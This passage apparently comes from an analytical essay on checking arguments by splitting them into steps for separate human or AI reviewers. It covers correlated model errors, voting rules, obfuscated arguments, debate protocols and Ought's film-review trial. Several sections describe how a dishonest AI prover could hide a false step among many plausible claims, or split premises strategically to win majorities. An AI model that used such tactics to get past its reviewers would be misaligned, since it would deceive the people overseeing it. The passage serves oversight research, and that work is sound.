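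Unanimous AI verdicts are therefore less reassuring than they look. On one of Kohli's sets of 1,000 questions, all nine models agreed 319 times and were wrong in 9.1% of those cases. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong in about 0.02%. Rewording the question or making the models' answers more random barely changed the correlation between their errors, and asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly increased it.

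Asking one model the same question several times helps even less. Pavlíček and colleagues' main test was close to a claim check, since every model judged each claim from the same fixed packet of evidence. The small model got 186 of 300 verdicts right with one reading and 196 with a majority vote of five readings. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models cast votes on behalf of people, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so the repeat runs added almost nothing to the first.

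*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that extra votes by one model on a mathematical proof helped at first and then stopped helping. The same model separated good proofs from bad ones much better when it judged whether one specific suspected error was real, although it still saw the whole proof. A coordinator with spare computing power may therefore gain more from asking new questions about a step than from collecting more votes on the old one.

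Letting the sessions communicate doesn't help either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies of a model read one another's estimates and revise their own, the spread of answers within a group shrank by 93%, but the error they shared stayed the same. A coordinator who saw only the final answers could easily mistake their agreement for strong confirmation.

It is hard to predict which models will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers several hundred models, reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. In Pavlíček and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model's errors resembled those of Google's Gemma more than those of a smaller Qwen.

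Mixing strong and weak models adds independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent reviewers to 3.8. But the weaker models also made more mistakes. On one set of questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second, harder set, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

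A coordinator should therefore test candidate models on old cases with known answers, and count several copies of the same model on one step as little more than one reviewer. Choosing at random from several models at least keeps the author from knowing which one will read a given step. If only a few people are available, they should probably do the link check. It needs only one packet in the water case, and Kohli's results suggest that people's mistakes overlap less than models' mistakes on this kind of task.

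## Combining the separate verdicts into one

The simplest way to combine verdicts is the weakest-link rule, under which an argument passes only if reviewers accept every step. This suits most arguments, because a conclusion that needs all of its premises loses its support when one is false. But reviewers make mistakes, and they have many chances to make them in a long argument.

Suppose an argument has 20 steps with one reviewer each. A reviewer wrongly rejects a sound step 5% of the time and misses a bad one 30% of the time. Assume also that their mistakes are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. Then:

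- A sound argument passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.
- An argument with one bad step passes with probability 0.95¹⁹ × 0.30, or about 11%.

Almost two thirds of sound arguments fail, even though reviewers correctly accept 95% of sound steps. For 90% of sound arguments to pass, reviewers could wrongly reject at most about one sound step in 190.

The coordinator can give each step to three reviewers and follow the majority. A sound step then fails only if at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The same calculation gives a 21.6% chance of missing a bad step. The table shows how this rule and some others affect the verdict on the whole argument.

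| Who must accept each step | Reviews needed | Sound arguments that pass | Arguments with one bad step that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer | 20 | 36% | 11% |
| Two of three | 60 | 86% | 19% |
| Three of five | 100 | 98% | 16% |
| All three | 60 | 5% | 0.1% |

A majority of three reviewers catches the bad step more often than a single reviewer does (78% of the time instead of 70%), but lets more bad arguments through. This is because single reviewers reject many bad arguments by luck. In 19% of cases, the reviewer of the bad step misses it, but another reviewer wrongly rejects a sound step. With panels of three, this happens in only 3% of cases.

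A panel's approval is still slightly better evidence than a single reviewer's that a report is sound. If half the reports a city receives are sound and the other half each contain one bad step, 76% of the reports that single reviewers approve are sound, compared with 82% for panels of three. A city whose present water treatment works well loses little by turning away good proposals, so it might prefer a stricter rule. Ought's results also depended on where it set its threshold.

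An option that takes less work is to have a fresh reviewer check the reason for each rejection. The packets already require a reason or a counterexample, and a sound 20-step argument gets only one wrong rejection on average, so the check adds little work. If it removed four out of five wrong rejections and no correct ones, 82% of sound arguments would pass, along with 25% of those with one bad step.

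The figures for panels depend heavily on reviewers making their mistakes independently. If three sessions of one AI model always made the same mistakes, a majority vote would leave the pass rates at 36% and 11%. Measured correlations between copies of a model are close to that extreme.

### Ten claims that are each 95% likely

A yes or no also leaves out how sure the reviewer was. The coordinator could ask for probabilities instead, but would then have to combine them. Suppose ten reviewers each rate a different claim as 95% likely, and claims they rate at 95% turn out true 95% of the time. The probability that all ten claims are true could still be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

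Counting over 100 reports like this one shows why. Each of the ten claims is false in five of them. If no two claims are ever false in the same report, 50 reports contain a false claim and the other 50 are entirely true. If the same five reports contain all the false claims, 95 are entirely true. Every other arrangement gives a number between 50 and 95. If the claims are independent, about 60% of the reports are entirely true (0.95¹⁰).

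For any n claims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

The probability that all the claims are true is at least one minus the sum of their separate chances of being false, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed that sum. (If the result is negative, the lower bound is zero.) The probability is at most that of the least likely claim, because all the claims can't be true more often than that one is. With 20 claims that each have a 95% chance of being true, the range runs from 0% to 95%, which is almost no information.

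The coordinator doesn't know how the claims depend on one another. Two claims that rest on the same water samples will tend to be false together, because a contaminated batch would undermine both. By contrast, the claims that a chemical dose is strong enough to kill the germs and weak enough to leave no taste will tend not to be false together, because the first fails if the dose is too low and the second if it is too high. A reviewer who sees only one of these claims can't report how it depends on the others, and the coordinator didn't ask the reviewers about this.

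Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe an extreme case from their work on debates between people. A debater knows that claims A and B can't both be true but has no idea which is false, and so reasonably gives each a probability of 50%. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that both are true, when the correct answer is zero. They solve this by making later answers conditional on earlier ones. The debater gives A a probability of 50%, then gives B a probability of 0% assuming A is true.

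If reviewers judge each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, they are no longer isolated from the rest of the argument. The packet for the tenth claim would have to list the other nine as assumptions, so its reviewer would see most of the argument. A reasonable compromise is for the coordinator, who has read everything, to look for claims that share a source or a likely cause of failure and ask conditional questions only about those.

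Rewards for accuracy can also distort the probabilities. Barnes and Christiano point out that if a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then 98% of the time a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98%. They therefore use a proper scoring rule, which punishes confident mistakes enough that people do best on average by stating what they believe. A coordinator who pays reviewers according to how their claims turn out should use one too.

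If the premises imply the conclusion, even a correct figure of 60% for the probability that all ten are true is only a minimum for the probability of the conclusion, because the water could be safe for a reason the report never mentions.

### The discursive dilemma

Majority votes can also produce a verdict that most reviewers would reject. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

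| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant loses if the court decides by premises but wins if it votes on the conclusion. List and Pettit also describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Separate majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay would be bearable, yet all three workers oppose the purchase because each rejects a different premise.

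In separate review, nobody fills in the last column, and the coordinator learns only that two out of three reviewers accepted each premise. The same totals could come from a pool in which two thirds accept both premises and one third rejects both, and most of that pool would accept the conclusion. As with the probabilities, the totals don't show how the judgments overlap.

A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a theorem about groups that vote on connected questions, as the court does. It shows that only a rule that lets one person decide everything can work for any set of consistent individual opinions, always give a complete and consistent group position, respect unanimous votes, and settle each question using only the votes on that question. Deciding by premises gives up the last property,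 because it derives the verdict on the conclusion from votes on other questions.

Deciding by premises, with a majority vote on each one, keeps the group's position consistent and its reasons open to inspection. It also wastes fewer correct judgments. Suppose two premises are both true and each of three reviewers judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently. A majority accepts any one premise about 90% of the time, so the group accepts both, and therefore the conclusion, about 80% of the time. If the group votes on the conclusion instead, a reviewer has to get both premises right to vote yes, and a majority does so only 70% of the time. With ten true premises, the figures are 33% and 3%. The drawback is that deciding by premises is slightly more lenient. If one of the two premises is false, the group wrongly accepts the conclusion 9% of the time, compared with 7% when it votes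 on the conclusion.

The main objection to deciding by premises is that the result depends on how someone divided the argument. If the court had treated "the defendant broke a valid contract" as a single step, two of its three judges would have rejected it, reversing the verdict without any judge changing their opinion. An AI that proposes its own split could exploit this by breaking an unpopular premise into parts that each win a majority. Deciding by premises also ignores any doubt about the argument as a whole. List and Pettit note that a group can instead keep its rejection of the conclusion and overturn one of the premises, but separate reviewers can't do this because they never vote on the conclusion.

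To keep the reviewers separate, the coordinator has to decide by premises, but can require more than a bare majority for each one. If fewer than a quarter of people reject each of two premises, more than half must accept both, by the same reasoning as for the ten claims. With k premises, the share who reject each one has to be below 1/(2k) to guarantee this. For the six premises of the water report, the limit is one in twelve, so a panel of three would have to approve each premise unanimously. With the 5% error rate from before, six sound premises would all get unanimous approval only 40% of the time.

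### A false step that nobody can find

All of this assumes that reviewers are more likely than not to recognise a bad step. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often prevent this, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. They had people debate physics problems, and for every problem they studied, it seemed possible to build an argument for the wrong answer that both debaters knew was flawed but in which neither could find the flaw.

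An example from formal logic shows how to construct such an argument. Let F be a false statement that the author wants to defend, and let A be any statement that is about 50% likely to be true as far as anyone involved can tell. The author makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, claim 2 is false, because F is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false, while claim 2 counts as true under the usual rules of logic. So exactly one claim is false, and anyone unsure about A can't tell which. The author can then defend each claim with two more of the same kind. This gives four claims, then eight, and after seven rounds 128, of which one is false. To a reviewer, each claim has only a 1 in 128 chance of being false.

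The general method works in ordinary language. The author picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest person would say, is probably true if the author's answer is right, and has an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. After many rounds of this, either the author is defending something true or the argument contains enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

If an argument has q steps and nobody can locate the one false step, each reviewer can honestly report only a 1/q chance that their own step is wrong. With 100 steps, each reviewer reports a 99% chance that their step is true. A coordinator who treats the steps as independent would calculate a 37% chance that all of them are true, when the real chance is zero. An honest argument with 100 slightly uncertain steps could produce the same numbers, so no formula that uses only those numbers can distinguish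 the two arguments.

Yes-or-no verdicts do no better. Reviewers can't distinguish the false step in an obfuscated argument from a sound step, so they wrongly approve it 95% of the time, not 30%. A 20-step obfuscated argument therefore passes 36% of the time, as often as a sound one. Giving each step to three reviewers raises both pass rates to 86%.

Separate review does have one advantage over debate here. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in their physics arguments except to look at every step, which separate reviewers do. That helps when a step is easy to judge once somebody looks at it. But even in the honest physics arguments, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to reach the right decision, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

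For some arguments, no step size works well. A computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number isn't prime, but if the number is the product of two large primes, no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a version in which the author claims that such a number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. At least one range does contain a factor, but no reviewer can tell which. If the coordinator keeps dividing until each step concerns a single number, each step is trivial to check, but there are far too many of them.

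An obfuscated argument does at least contain a false step. Combination errors don't, so finding them requires a different kind of check.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw, only to give sensible probabilities. Each round goes as follows:

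1. The prover divides the current claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round, and there claims that the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover gains points if the next round's probabilities show an error in the direction it named, and loses points if the error goes the other way.

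In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims. One of them is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten subclaims again in the next round, the error shrinks to 1 point at most. The prover therefore gains little from an obfuscated argument.

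An honest prover does better. If the estimator gives true claims low probabilities, the prover can follow the claim the estimator has most wrong. Eventually the estimator must correct itself or the human judge will contradict it, and the prover then collects the points. The available points grow each round so that this late gain outweighs earlier losses.

The estimator has to give a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, so its answer includes the dependence between subclaims that separate reviewers never see. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, so each split has to be small.

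The guarantees depend on several assumptions. An honest prover must be able to answer the original question and every subclaim correctly. The human judgment in the last round must be right. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover, and training must reach a point where the estimator has fully adapted to the prover's strategy. Even then, the protection against false answers holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

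For an honest prover to win, the argument must also be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number. When a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims, ρ equals q. That is the lower bound for the ten claims again, where ten 5% risks added up to a 50% risk. Without stability, the protocol may reject an honest argument, but it still gives a dishonest prover little to gain. (The original definition of stability contained an error that undermined the main theorem. A version from July 2026 corrects it by using each subclaim's own probability instead of conditional probabilities.)

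The only training experiment so far was discouraging but small. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained three language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play both prover and estimator on questions about long passages. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed its behaviour. The two larger models did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what this kind of training can teach. But models this small may be too weak for the task, and the experiment included no deliberately obfuscated arguments.

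### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a simpler protocol. The first debater again divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater either objects that the argument is too sensitive to small mistakes or picks a subclaim at random to examine further. If the objection is right, the first debater loses at once. A human judges the last subclaim.

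To measure sensitivity, the second debater gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. This is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate.

Suppose the claim is that most of 60 studies support a drug, and the first debater says that 40 of them do. The claim is false only if the debater is wrong about at least 10 of those 40, so a weight of 1/10 on each is enough, and ρ is 4. If the claim is false, a study picked at random from the 40 has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing it. But if the debater says that 50 out of 99 studies support the drug, a single mistake overturns the majority, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. For the same reason, an argument that needs all of its q steps has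 a sensitivity of q.

In a tree with d levels and a sensitivity of ρ, the second debater catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, that is 1 in 64, so over 300 repetitions the debater would miss a false answer every time with a probability of less than 1%. If each claim had 60 subclaims, the full tree would have 216,000 endpoints.

This protocol covers the same kinds of problem as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees, which hold for each question. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. The second debater doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, or even estimate how likely each one is to be false. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgment is asking people questions. Such a protocol needs a number of human answers roughly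 proportional to ρᵈ to check a tree with sensitivity ρ at every level.

Random checks can also work without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study a single AI that has to prove a result based on many human judgments. If the result would stay the same with up to 10% of those judgments wrong, a false result requires more than 10% to be wrong. Checking 44 at random then has a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong judgment, whether there are a thousand judgments or a million. The AI also has to prove that it combined the judgments correctly. If a single wrong judgment can change the result, somebody has to check them all.

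None of this satisfies Barnes. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced their protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she praised the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated was always a safe option. The hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and a limit on sensitivity rejects many of them.

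Separate review handles weakest-link arguments, which are the kind most sensitive to a single false step. That matters little for the water report, because the coordinator can have reviewers check all six premises. For an argument with thousands of steps, the coordinator could ask the author for several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain. If the city requires two out of three lines to hold up, and all three pass review, one undetected false step in one line can't overturn the conclusion. But the coordinator has to make sure that the three lines don't share a premise and that an honest author could find three.

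## A trial in which each person judged one step

The closest known test of separate review with human reviewers is an experiment Ought published in January 2020. Participants judged single steps of short arguments about film reviews, without seeing the review or the other steps.

An earlier and more ambitious design had not worked. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge, who could read at most 650 characters, had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a record review and which was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each pair of answers went to a new judge, who could ask more. One game ran for over two months and used 195 assignments by 22 people without reaching an answer. The team had also hoped that players would discover good strategies by themselves, but many of their strategies suited only that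 game. The team decided to devise strategies itself and test them on much smaller trees.

### How the trial worked

For each argument, an Ought employee became the "expert" by reading a whole film review, picked at random. The expert wrote a root claim about the review, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations", and had to be at least 90% sure it was true or at least 90% sure it was false. They then built a tree to support the claim, even if it was false. A second expert read the same review and added rebuttals, which were quotations meant to undermine particular steps, for example by showing that a supporting quotation was out of context.

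Each argument came in three versions:

- Depth 0 was the root claim alone.
- Depth 1 was the root claim with quotations for and against it.
- Depth 2 was the root claim, the subclaims that supported it, and quotations for and against.

A depth-2 tree needed one link check on the root claim and a claim check on each subclaim, with about three subclaims on average. The packet for a claim check contained about 400 characters, half supporting quotations and half rebuttals, from a review that could be 5,000 characters long. The packet for the link check could reach 600 characters because it included up to 400 characters of subclaims. Reviewers gave a probability from 0% to 100% and a written explanation.

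The analysis covers the 49 trees for which every step had at least four judgments. The experts judged 24 of the root claims true and 25 false. At depth 2 the trees had 207 steps and received 1,552 judgments, or about 32 per tree.

### Turning probabilities into verdicts

Each step had several reviewers who gave different probabilities, so the team needed a rule for accepting a step. The rule takes a chosen percentile of the reviewers' probabilities and accepts the step if that figure is above a chosen threshold. If four reviewers say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails at any threshold of 17.5% or more. A low percentile gives the most doubtful reviewers the most influence. The weakest-link rule then determines whether the whole tree passes.

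Three measures describe how well the verdicts matched the experts' opinions:

- Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true.
- Recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepts.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts, on true and false claims together, that are correct.

A procedure that accepts one true claim and rejects all others has perfect precision but very poor recall. Ought cared most about precision because a review is meant to keep out false conclusions.

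### Results

Reviewers who saw only the root claim did no better than chance. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 original claims right. Any success at depth 2 must therefore come from the arguments, not from what people already believed about films.

Depth-2 results depended heavily on the settings. The numbers of accepted claims in the last three rows of this table are calculated from the published rates.

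| Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

(For the third row, Ought's text counts nine false claims accepted and lists nine trees, but the precision and accuracy in its own table fit only eight.)

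The team picked the settings in the first row after seeing the data, by searching for the highest recall with a precision above 0.8. Only one of the 11 claims accepted under those settings was false, but a search over so many combinations can produce good results even from noise. The same search on the depth-0 answers, where reviewers were only guessing, found settings with a precision of 1.0, which accepted two claims, both true.

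The settings in the third row are a more natural choice, because they accept a step when roughly three quarters of its reviewers think it more likely true than false. With those settings, the procedure accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size with so few trees. Rejecting every claim without reading it would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

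Very low scores were a good sign that a claim was false, which is further evidence that reviewers noticed something. Using the 25th percentile, nine of the trees for false claims had a step that scored below 25%, compared with only one of the trees for true claims. If a coordinator had rejected those ten arguments, 23 of the 24 true claims would have passed, but so would 16 of the 25 false ones.

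### Why one doubter mattered so much

With four to a dozen reviewers, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest answer. So under the settings in the first row, a tree failed if any one of its roughly 32 judgments was much below 23%. This rule did better than requiring broad agreement, even though it seems far too strict.

The likely reason is that reviewers tended to accept what they read. The average answer was above 50% for most steps, including most of those with claims the experts had written to be false. Some true claims got high scores from nearly everyone, but no false claim was scored low as consistently. Averaging would have let more false claims through, whereas a low percentile partly corrects for reviewers' leniency. But the low percentile has a flaw in this data set, because some steps had exactly four judgments and others had more. A step with more reviewers is more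 likely to get a very low answer from at least one of them, whether or not the step is bad.

Reviewers of the same step often disagreed widely. Ought suspects that the task wasn't clear enough and suggests trying something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. But some disagreement may remain even with clear instructions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that methods of this kind assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, although experts are likely to disagree about some subtasks of a hard problem. Its example is deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. In the water report, reviewers should agree on the average of twelve temperatures, but may well disagree on whether a laboratory trial is enough evidence about a city's treatment plant.

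### The high-school activists

One false root claim, in simplified form, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The two supporting quotations, from a critic's review, were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A reviewer who sees only these will probably picture teenagers. The critic meant immature adults, and in the full review the first phrase describes a cliché about activists that the critic accuses the film of using.

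The second expert knew that the claim was false but struggled to show it in 200 characters. Several remarks in the review suggest that the characters are older (one is a college graduate, for example), but they are scattered through the text. Ought describes the general pattern with probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the whole review. Then

- P(S | q) > 0.6
- P(S | q, t) < 0.1

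The quotation alone makes the claim more likely than not, but the rest of the review makes it very unlikely. A reviewer who answers 60% has therefore judged the packet correctly. Using more reviewers, or more careful ones, wouldn't help because the evidence they need isn't in the packet.

In other cases, a slightly longer quotation of perhaps 300 characters would have been enough. A coordinator can fix these cases by raising the limit, or by letting the rebuttal's writer state a fact in their own words, such as "One member of the group has finished college", and back it with a quotation. Ought proposed the second kind of rebuttal but had not tried it.

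### The film banned in China

In the other example, the reviewers had everything they needed. The false root claim, again simplified, was that the critic is glad that a film's political statement reached the world despite a ban in China. It rested on four subclaims:

1. The critic emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
2. The critic emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
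3. The critic describes the film's politically charged reception.
4. The critic is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of these says that the critic is glad about the political statement in particular. According to Ought, the critic was instead excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The film may be Zhang Yimou's *To Live*, although the experiment's report doesn't name it. In his review of *To Live* (1994), Ebert finds it exciting to see new films emerge from China, calls them history being written, and describes the director as standing apart from political currents.

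This is a combination error. The reviewers who missed it were doing a link check and could see all four subclaims and the conclusion. The rebuttal couldn't help them either, because its writer could only quote the review, and no passage in it states that the subclaims leave something out.

The mistake may have come partly from the question, which was how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. A critic who stresses a film's politics and is pleased that the film is spreading may also be pleased that its politics are spreading, so a fairly high probability isn't absurd. A request for a counterexample, like the one in the water report's link packet, might have worked better. The reviewer could then have described a critic who admires the film as art and would be just as pleased without the politics, though the trial didn't test that wording.

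Failures like this were common. The team judged that overlooked gaps in the evidence contributed to eight of the nine false positives it examined, and that overly complex steps also contributed to eight. Participants in Park and colleagues' study also noticed skipped steps less often than other errors when they read complete explanations, so the mistake isn't limited to reviewers who see steps separately. The steps in this trial were short, but judging even a short step can require a reviewer to weigh quotations against rebuttals and notice exactly what a claim commits its author to.

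### True claims that failed

The procedure also rejected 12 true claims at the 25th percentile and 50% threshold. Eight of these rejections were due in substantial part to mistakes by the person who built the tree, such as writing a subclaim more specific than the quotations could support. A real coordinator could reduce these mistakes by having a second person check each tree.

Indirect evidence, which contributed to six of the rejections, is harder to deal with. One review describes how a woman called Ruth meets an old racist at work, sits in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and has a stranger in a bar spoil a plot twist in her new book. The paragraph gives a favourable impression of the film, but no single sentence in it is strong evidence of the film's quality, so an expert can't prove the point with a short quotation. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases. They might,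 but someone would still have to put the overall impression into words that a reviewer can check.

### What the trial cannot settle

Nobody in the experiment read a complete depth-2 argument and then judged it, so it's impossible to tell how many of the errors came from separating the reviewers. The experts read the whole review, but their opinions served as the correct answers, so they can't also serve as a comparison group. Adding a group that read complete arguments would have been easy, because an average depth-2 tree contained at most about 1,900 characters of subclaims, quotations and rebuttals, which takes a couple of minutes to read.

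The comparison between depths comes closest to filling this gap. A depth-1 argument has only one step, so its reviewer sees all of it, but the argument is much smaller. With settings chosen after the fact in the same way, depth 1 had a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65 across all 51 trees. Depth 2 was slightly better on all three, but the difference may be due to chance, and some depth-2 reviewers also had more text to work with. The trial therefore gives no clear evidence that dividing an argument into subclaims improved the verdict.

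The trial also provides almost no evidence about manipulation, which is the main reason to separate reviewers. The experts who defended false claims tried to build a case for them, but they didn't test thousands of wordings to see which persuaded people, and they had no information about individual reviewers to exploit. Their trees contained no stories or flattery for the procedure to remove. Ought also notes that untrained experts may be worse at supporting false claims than true ones, which would make their false claims easier to catch than a skilled deceiver's.

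Participants were only partly separated, because the pool was so small that many people judged several steps of the same tree. The team avoided this where it could, asked participants whether seeing other steps had contaminated their judgments, and excluded the judgments of those who said yes. No participant saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. Some may still have been influenced by an argument they had seen before without realising it or saying so. The instructions also changed slightly during the trial, though the team didn't think this affected the results.

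Finally, the claims were not a fair sample of claims about film reviews, let alone of arguments in general. The person who built each tree also chose its root claim, and was told to pick one that suited a depth-2 tree. The conclusions were always close to the text. An argument about water treatment requires longer inferences, and its reviewers can't determine what is true by reading one page.

### Later experiments

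The trial doesn't appear to have been replicated. Evans (2020) shared the results on an online forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented that they didn't seem very conclusive and asked whether there had been any follow-up, but nobody answered him there. In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought called its findings from this period brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task. When an experiment failed, the team often couldn't tell whether the method was bad or the task was unsuitable. By the time of that session, Ought had moved on to Elicit, an AI research assistant that also breaks questions into parts.

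*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test with people. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and sent people the subtasks where its confidence was lowest. It then combined all the answers into one. Participants saw the full list of subtasks, so this was not separate review. The paper is also inconsistent about whether they saw the model's proposed answers.

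The procedure improved results by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, but the model sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks there, so its own answers probably explain most of the improvement. There was no gain on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The model made subtasks about a conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to judge that. Xu and colleagues tested this method on 191 questions from eight sources, so the figures for each source are rough.

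Other trials with people have mostly studied debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges saw extracts from a text with or without arguments for both possible answers, and the arguments didn't help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 from the arguments of one or two AI systems, with no access to the sources.

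Unlike Ought's trial, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) included arguments that played on people's biases. Of the 196 judges who faced such an argument and explained their decision in writing, 62% sided with the debater who used it. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but no type of reasoning protected judges from the bias. These judges had heard both sides, and the experiment had no group in which each person judged a single step.

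## Errors that no single step contains

The error in the argument about the film banned in China was in how its subclaims combined to support the root claim. Combination errors like this take several forms, and the form affects who might find the error. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of error | Example | Can claim checks catch it? | Can link checks catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A term changes meaning | The treated water is safe, meaning within the limits for adults. Safe water, meaning water harmless to infants, can go into baby formula. So the treated water can go into baby formula. | No | Yes, if the packet gives both meanings |
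| Conditions do not overlap | The filter removes lead when the water flows slowly. It removes sand when the water flows fast. So it removes both at once. | No | Yes, if the wording keeps the conditions |
| The same evidence counts twice | University engineers found the pipes sound. A newspaper reported that the pipes are sound. So two independent sources agree. (The newspaper relied on the engineers.) | No | Only if the packet names the newspaper's source |
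| Assumptions cannot all hold | The city will spend €6 million on pumps this year. It will spend €5 million on the reservoir. It will spend no more than €10 million in total. | Seldom | Only if the question asks whether all the premises can be true |
| The order implies a false cause | The city changed its treatment method. Complaints about the taste stopped. (They stopped a month before the change.) | No | Only if the argument states the cause outright |
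| The author omits a fact | The method worked in two other cities. So it will probably work here. (It failed in five more.) | No | No, though the reviewer may call the inference weak |
| A true statement implies something false | Nobody fell ill during the trial. (Nobody drank the water.) | No | Only if a later step relies on the false implication |

A link reviewer usually needs the packet to contain the detail that reveals the fault. Sometimes the coordinator can also turn a combination error into an ordinary false statement. If every packet defines "safe" as within the limits for adults, the claim that safe water can go into baby formula is false, and a claim reviewer can reject it.

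The spending plans reveal a weakness in the water report's link packet, which the reviewer uses to look for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If the premises can't all be true, no such case exists, so a careful reviewer has to approve any conclusion the author attaches to them. At least one of the three spending claims must be false, but a reviewer who sees only one claim and the budget line behind it is unlikely to know which.

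Some checking systems, including the one in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), assume that these errors don't occur.

One method has a language model split each claim into subclaims that are supposed to be independent and together equivalent to the original. A combination error occurs when the subclaims fail either condition, and the method can then give a false conclusion a high final confidence score.

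### Why better claim checks don't help

Suppose two versions of the water report have the same six premises. The sound version concludes that the treated water will be safe on any day when it is at 20 °C, while the faulty one concludes that it will be safe every day of the year. Claim reviewers never see the root claim, so they receive the same six packets in both cases and will approve all six equally often. This is true regardless of how skilled the reviewers are, how many there are, or whether they make the same mistakes as each other.

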